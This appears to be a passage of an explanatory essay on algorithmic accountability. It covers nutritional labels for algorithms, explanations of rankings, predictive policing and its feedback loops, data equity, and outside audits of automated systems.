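Jagadish justified the label to Michigan Engineering by comparing it to the label on a cereal box. He said he wants to know what is in the box, but not how the factory made it. Likewise, he thinks most people don't need the finer details of an algorithm, as long as they can find out what it does with their data and whether it could hurt them.

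This is a sensible limit on what to publish, because few people would read the code and a vendor can disclose the factors without giving away all its methods. But the harm sometimes comes from how an algorithm uses those factors. "Wages reported by employers" would have looked reasonable on a label for Michigan's software, which did harm by averaging those wages. Michigan Engineering suggests that a label could have warned Brian Russell that even an employer's rounding error might lead to a finding of fraud. That warning would have been very useful, but it is about the process, and none of the five parts has an obvious place for it.

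Jagadish wants the label to serve officials who buy software, people affected by its decisions, and investigators such as journalists and researchers. A buyer can use all five parts to compare products or send one back. An investigator can use the fairness and stability results to decide where to look, but still needs access to the system to check that the vendor reported them correctly. The label is least useful to affected people like Dee, who wants to know why she came last.

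### Why did Dee come last?

Stoyanovich and Goodman wrote their label for people who use a ranking, such as students choosing a department. They said that a person in the ranking instead needs an explanation of her position and how to improve it.

*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) presents software that could provide this. Stoyanovich is a co-author, but Jagadish is not. The software replaces some of a person's scores with those of other people in the ranking, measures how far her rank moves, and averages the results over different combinations of factors. If Dee had Cho's test score, the best of the four, she would still be last. With Ana's interview mark, she would score 88.5 and come second. The employer could also tell her that an interview mark of 63 would have put her ahead of Cho.

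Even then, Dee wouldn't know whether she deserved the 40. To challenge the mark, she needs the interviewer's notes and someone who can change it. Colorado's new law comes closer to giving her that than any label does, because it includes rights to correct data and ask for a human review.

### Do labels change what people do?

There is little direct evidence that labels on algorithms change people's decisions. Yang and colleagues demonstrated their tool on data about departments, defendants and borrowers, but did not test whether people who read the labels chose differently. Four years later, Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta (2022) still called for field studies of how people make decisions with rankings, especially because the people ranked have little say in how others use their data.

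Food labels have a longer record. In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019), Shangguan and colleagues combined the results of 60 studies and found that labelling reduced the calories people consumed by about 7 percent. In the few studies that measured it, manufacturers responded to labelling by cutting the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64 percent.

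If software vendors behaved similarly, a label could help even if hardly anyone read it, because a vendor might fix an embarrassing result before publishing it. But food companies worry about losing customers who can buy another brand. Dee can't choose which software an employer uses to rank her, so the pressure on the vendor would have to come from the employer.

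## What harm remains when the data and the algorithm are sound?

Checks and labels can expose a faulty system, but a system can still harm people when it works as intended. Jagadish (2015) gives predictive policing as an example in *The promise and perils of predictive policing based on big data*, an essay for the website The Conversation. Predictive policing uses crime records and other data to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it.

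Jagadish is enthusiastic about predicting where burglaries will happen. Records of similar houses on similar days give a rough probability that a particular house will be burgled today. An insurer can add up these probabilities over a year to set a premium. A police department can add them up across a neighbourhood to decide where to send officers, whose presence may deter burglars. He writes that this "seems like a win all around".

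Predictions about people worry Jagadish more. The insurer's errors tend to cancel out over many houses and days, but when police act on an estimate about one man, he suffers all the harm if it misleads them.

### Tyrone Brown and the other 999

Police in Kansas City singled out Tyrone Brown because he was friends with known gang members. They told him they were watching him and would deal with him severely if he slipped up. Jagadish argues that the algorithm "didn't 'make a mistake'" in picking out someone like Brown. He may have been more likely than most people to commit a murder, but that doesn't mean he had killed someone or would.

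Jagadish illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a typical citizen has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a murder and Brown has a one-in-a-thousand chance. It makes statistical sense for the police to concentrate on Brown, who is a thousand times as likely to kill someone. But among a thousand people like him there will be one murderer and 999 innocent people. Jagadish asks how much we are willing to inconvenience or harm the 999 to stop the one.

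The algorithm can't settle that, because it depends on what the police do with the list. Helping the thousand people on it find work would hurt hardly any of them, while following them all in patrol cars would hurt most. It also depends on whether the action works. If a warning deters one in five would-be murderers, the police must warn 5,000 people to prevent one murder. In a city of a million, the 999,000 people not on the list would commit about one murder between them, so the police would still miss about half the murderers.

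Even if better prediction let the police find people with a one-in-ten risk, nine in ten would still be innocent, and the police might feel entitled to treat them more harshly. Jagadish thinks certainty is out of reach even with perfect data, because algorithms find correlations and people have free will.

Real lists can be much less selective than his imaginary one. Before 2019, about 38 percent of the people in the London police's gang database scored zero for risk of violence, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a review of research. Police were more than twice as likely to stop and search people in the database as people outside it, though being listed may not have been the cause.

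The Kansas City algorithm would also be hard to verify. Even if the one-in-a-thousand figure were exact, there would be a 37 percent chance that nobody on a list of 1,000 killed anyone, so a department could not tell a good score from a useless one by counting murders on a list that short.

Jagadish later became more cautious about judging people by their friends. In *The Many Facets of Data Equity* (2021), Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe point out that a defendant may know many people with convictions partly because of poverty and past discrimination by the courts and police. They want analysts to consider this before concluding that he is a higher risk. By that standard, Jagadish was rather lenient on the algorithm in his 2015 essay.

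### How patrols change the data

Jagadish asks readers to imagine having points on their driving record and a patrol car behind them on every trip. Most drivers occasionally roll through a stop sign or go five miles an hour over the limit, but the driver being followed gets a ticket every time, and their record gets worse.

The same thing can happen to a neighbourhood, though Jagadish doesn't apply the analogy to the patrols he praised earlier. Suppose drug offences are equally common in two neighbourhoods, and each patrol car records five a month. With three cars in the north and two in the south, police record 15 offences in the north and 10 in the south. If the software sends a sixth car north, next month's figures are 20 and 10, and the north appears to have twice as much drug crime. Dividing the cars in proportion to recorded crime would not correct the error, because it would preserve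 the original three-to-two split.

The statistician Kristian Lum and her colleague William Isaac tested this with police data from Oakland, California. Lum describes the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. They ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used crime-mapping program, on the city's 2010 drug-crime records to predict drug crime for each day of 2011. Then they used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived.

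Drug use appeared to be spread across the city and roughly equal between races. But according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the algorithm would have sent police to places where they would target black people at about twice the rate of white people. Lum found no fault in the program itself. She said it "did exactly what we asked" because it had learned the patterns in police records.

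This was a simulation, and it assumed that people commit drug offences where they live. Drug crime is also especially likely to show a feedback loop, because police mostly record it where they go looking. The Los Angeles police used PredPol to predict car theft and theft from cars, and chose it partly because it did not use arrest data. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, avoiding arrest data reduces the problem but does not remove it. Officers on patrol also file crime reports, and emergency calls may come disproportionately from wealthier residents, as researchers suspect they do in New Delhi.

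By 2021 Jagadish had accepted the point about patrols. He and his co-authors explain in *The Many Facets of Data Equity* that people call the police about a murder or a noisy party, but seldom about jaywalking or minor drug possession. Those offences enter the record only if an officer sees them and decides to act, a choice that has historically been racially biased. Using the record to plan patrols can then create what Jagadish and his co-authors call a "vicious cycle", so a police force that began with sound data could spoil the data by acting on them.

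### Did predictive policing reduce crime?

In 2015 Jagadish wrote that falling crime rates supported the case for predictive patrols, and linked to a University of California news item about a trial. Later evidence is weaker than that suggests. *Five Ethical Challenges* notes that there is little evidence that data-driven policing prevents crime, and also little that it discriminates.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) is more favourable, describing the results of predicting crime by place as promising but mixed. It reports much stronger evidence for hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few places where most crime happens. Jagadish may therefore be right that extra patrols deter burglars, but a department might get much of that benefit from an ordinary crime map.

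Some of the programmes he mentioned have since ended. He noted that *Time* magazine had named predictive policing one of the best inventions of 2011, citing Santa Cruz, California, in particular. In June 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol that spring. It had already dropped a programme that scored individuals, after an audit found that officers applied it inconsistently. Oakland's council voted to ban predictive policing in January 2021. Chicago ended the list of high-risk people that Jagadish had called controversial, after evaluators found little evidence that it reduced crime, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026).

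Other police forces are expanding their use of prediction. Spitler (2026), in *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, describes companies that still sell software to American police departments and say it can pinpoint where crime is likely. In Britain, several forces already use predictive analytics, according to RUSI's *Police.AI*. The MP Siân Berry proposed a ban in June 2025, Computer Weekly reported. The campaign group Statewatch also wants a ban, having found a "clear trend" towards such systems among European police, according to eucrim's *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*.

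The closest current parallel to Jagadish's patrol car is a programme run by the US Border Patrol. Cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Local police may then stop a flagged driver for speeding, tinted windows or a dangling air freshener, and question and search them, according to an investigation that PBS carried in November 2025. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026) reports that the agency's predictive units also analyse people's financial activity. The drivers are not suspects in any particular crime. One was carrying cannabis products home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed farm in California, according to The New Republic. Police who search enough cars will find something in a few of them, whether or not the algorithm works well.

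### Accurate models that make change harder

Jagadish devotes a module of his course to harms that remain when a system raises no concerns about fairness, validity or privacy. Coursera's outline calls them "systemic" and says they are often the hardest to address. One is ossification, the tendency of algorithms trained on past data to preserve past patterns and make change harder.

Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts that people from a poor district are more likely to default. The bank refuses them loans, so they can't start businesses or build up a record of repayment. The prediction is then right again the next year, so there is no error to fix. If this bank changes its policy, its competitors may still refuse the same people, because their models were trained on much the same history. Human loan officers could be just as prejudiced, but they were less consistent, so one of them would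 occasionally lend to someone from the district and find that she repaid.

The other systemic harm is information asymmetry, where one party to a transaction knows much more than the other. Information technology generally narrows this gap by making facts easier to find, but large datasets widen it again in favour of whoever can get and analyse them. In *The Many Facets of Data Equity*, Jagadish and his co-authors explain that a company can learn from all its customers, while each customer knows only her own dealings with it.

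An insurer might discover that customers who have renewed twice rarely compare prices, and raise the premium for all of them. It could do this equally to men and women of every race and pass a test for discrimination. The authors consider the European right to see one's own data a more substantial step than privacy policies. But a customer who used this right would see her own two renewals, not what the insurer had learned from other customers' renewals.

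### What the 2019 panel wanted

Most decision-makers use algorithms to be more efficient, not to decide more fairly, according to *The Responsibility Challenge for Data* (Jagadish, Bonchi and colleagues, 2019), the outline for a database conference panel that Jagadish moderated. The outline adds that risk scores in criminal justice often gain efficiency at the expense of fairness. It gives no figures, but Michigan's unemployment agency fits the pattern of seeking efficiency, since it laid off its fraud investigators as it brought in the software.

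They also complain that computer scientists have defined fairness without drawing on the large literature about it in the humanities and social sciences. Group fairness, roughly, requires comparable results for different groups, and individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. Neither would help the 999 innocent people much, because the police could choose suspects from every race in proportion, threaten them all in the same words, and still threaten all 999.

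The panel's most practical suggestion is to analyse data to expose bad policy. Its example is stop-and-frisk, under which New York police stopped and searched people in the street. The panel asks whether researchers could infer the programme's real aim from the records, compare it with the written orders and, with public support, bring about change. Police records are better suited to this than to predicting crime, because the question here is what the police did.

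In their outline for an earlier panel, in 2018, Stoyanovich and colleagues asked whether society can accept algorithms that come with no guarantee of correctness, and whether the answer depends on the stakes and on whether a government or a private company is using them. The panel isn't evidence of Jagadish's own opinions, because the organisers assigned positions in advance and the outline doesn't identify who would argue which side.

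### Data equity

In 2021 Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe brought many of these concerns together under the name "data equity". Equality, as they use the word, means treating everyone the same, whereas equity means treating people according to their needs so that they end up more equal. Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe (2021), in *COVID-19 Brings Data Equity Challenges to the Fore*, divide the problem into four parts:

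| Kind of equity | What it requires | What went wrong, or could, in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Data that include neglected groups | Unequal access to tests left some cases uncounted |
| Feature | The details needed to detect unfairness | For a time, only Louisiana released demographic details of its cases |
| Access | Fair access to data and results | A state might keep its case data from outsiders |
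| Outcome | Watching for harm after launch | A contact-tracing app might expose an infected person to harassment |

Harm can remain even if every record is correct. *The Many Facets of Data Equity* gives the example of new school bus routes in Boston. The routes used resources better and were more equitable, but families rejected them because the changes disrupted their schedules.

The authors say fair outcomes require accountability. They want organisations to disclose how a system reaches its results and to give people redress. They offer the American credit score as a modest model, because people can see their score and what creditors have reported about them, and can challenge mistakes. The right to correct mistakes would not have helped Tyrone Brown much, because his friends really were gang members and he needed a way to challenge how the police used that fact.

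Jagadish and colleagues say people should be accountable for what they do in an emergency, too. An official who releases private data in a crisis should accept an investigation afterwards and have to show that the emergency was real and that the benefit outweighed the harm.

Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, credit the 2021 work with laying the foundation for data equity. They make accountability one of its "pillars", alongside fairness, transparency, ethics and privacy. Under this pillar, researchers, funders, policymakers and developers must record their main decisions and set up ways to remedy harm. They also warn that equitable data do not guarantee equitable decisions. Jagadish and his co-authors had been blunter about their own project, admitting that efforts to define data equity could turn out to be largely "happy talk"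 that leaves inequality unchanged.

### When the people in charge already know

Disclosure works only if someone who receives the facts acts on them. Michigan Engineering raises this objection to Jagadish's nutritional label, using the Sabre booking system as its example. The head of American Airlines already knew that the system was rigged, so he would have learned nothing new from a label.

The article presents outside audits as a response. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tests systems without their owners' cooperation. In a scraping audit, a program sends a website thousands of requests and collects the results. In a "sock puppet" audit, researchers create fake users and compare how the site treats them. Such tests have shown that Google favoured its own services in search results and that Uber favoured certain neighbourhoods.

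Auditors may break a website's terms of service, which courts had often treated as a violation of federal computer crime law. Wilson and four others challenged this in a suit against the US Justice Department, and in 2020 a judge held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under that law. But sock puppets, or fake users, are little use for auditing a police risk score, because a researcher can't create a fake person with friends in a gang for the police to assess. Auditors of such systems need the code or the records, which police can usually withhold unless the law requires disclosure.

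Cardoso (2026), writing for the British campaign group Liberty in *Police use of AI*, argues for legal duties. In 2023, police chiefs in England and Wales signed a covenant promising transparent and accountable use of AI, which she says they have yet to keep. In Bristol, the police and city council put data on more than 90 percent of the population into a database for building predictive models, some of which gave adults and children risk scores. An ethics committee warned in 2016 that the public must be told, but nobody told them. The police later withdrew two models, after years of use, because the scores were inaccurate.

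Cardoso wants a regulator with real power over police technology, and a rule that police forces can get money for new tools only if they show that the tools are effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. Under such a rule, the police in Bristol would have had to test their scores before using them on residents. To protect someone like Brown, the regulator would also have to examine what officers planned to do with a score that passed.
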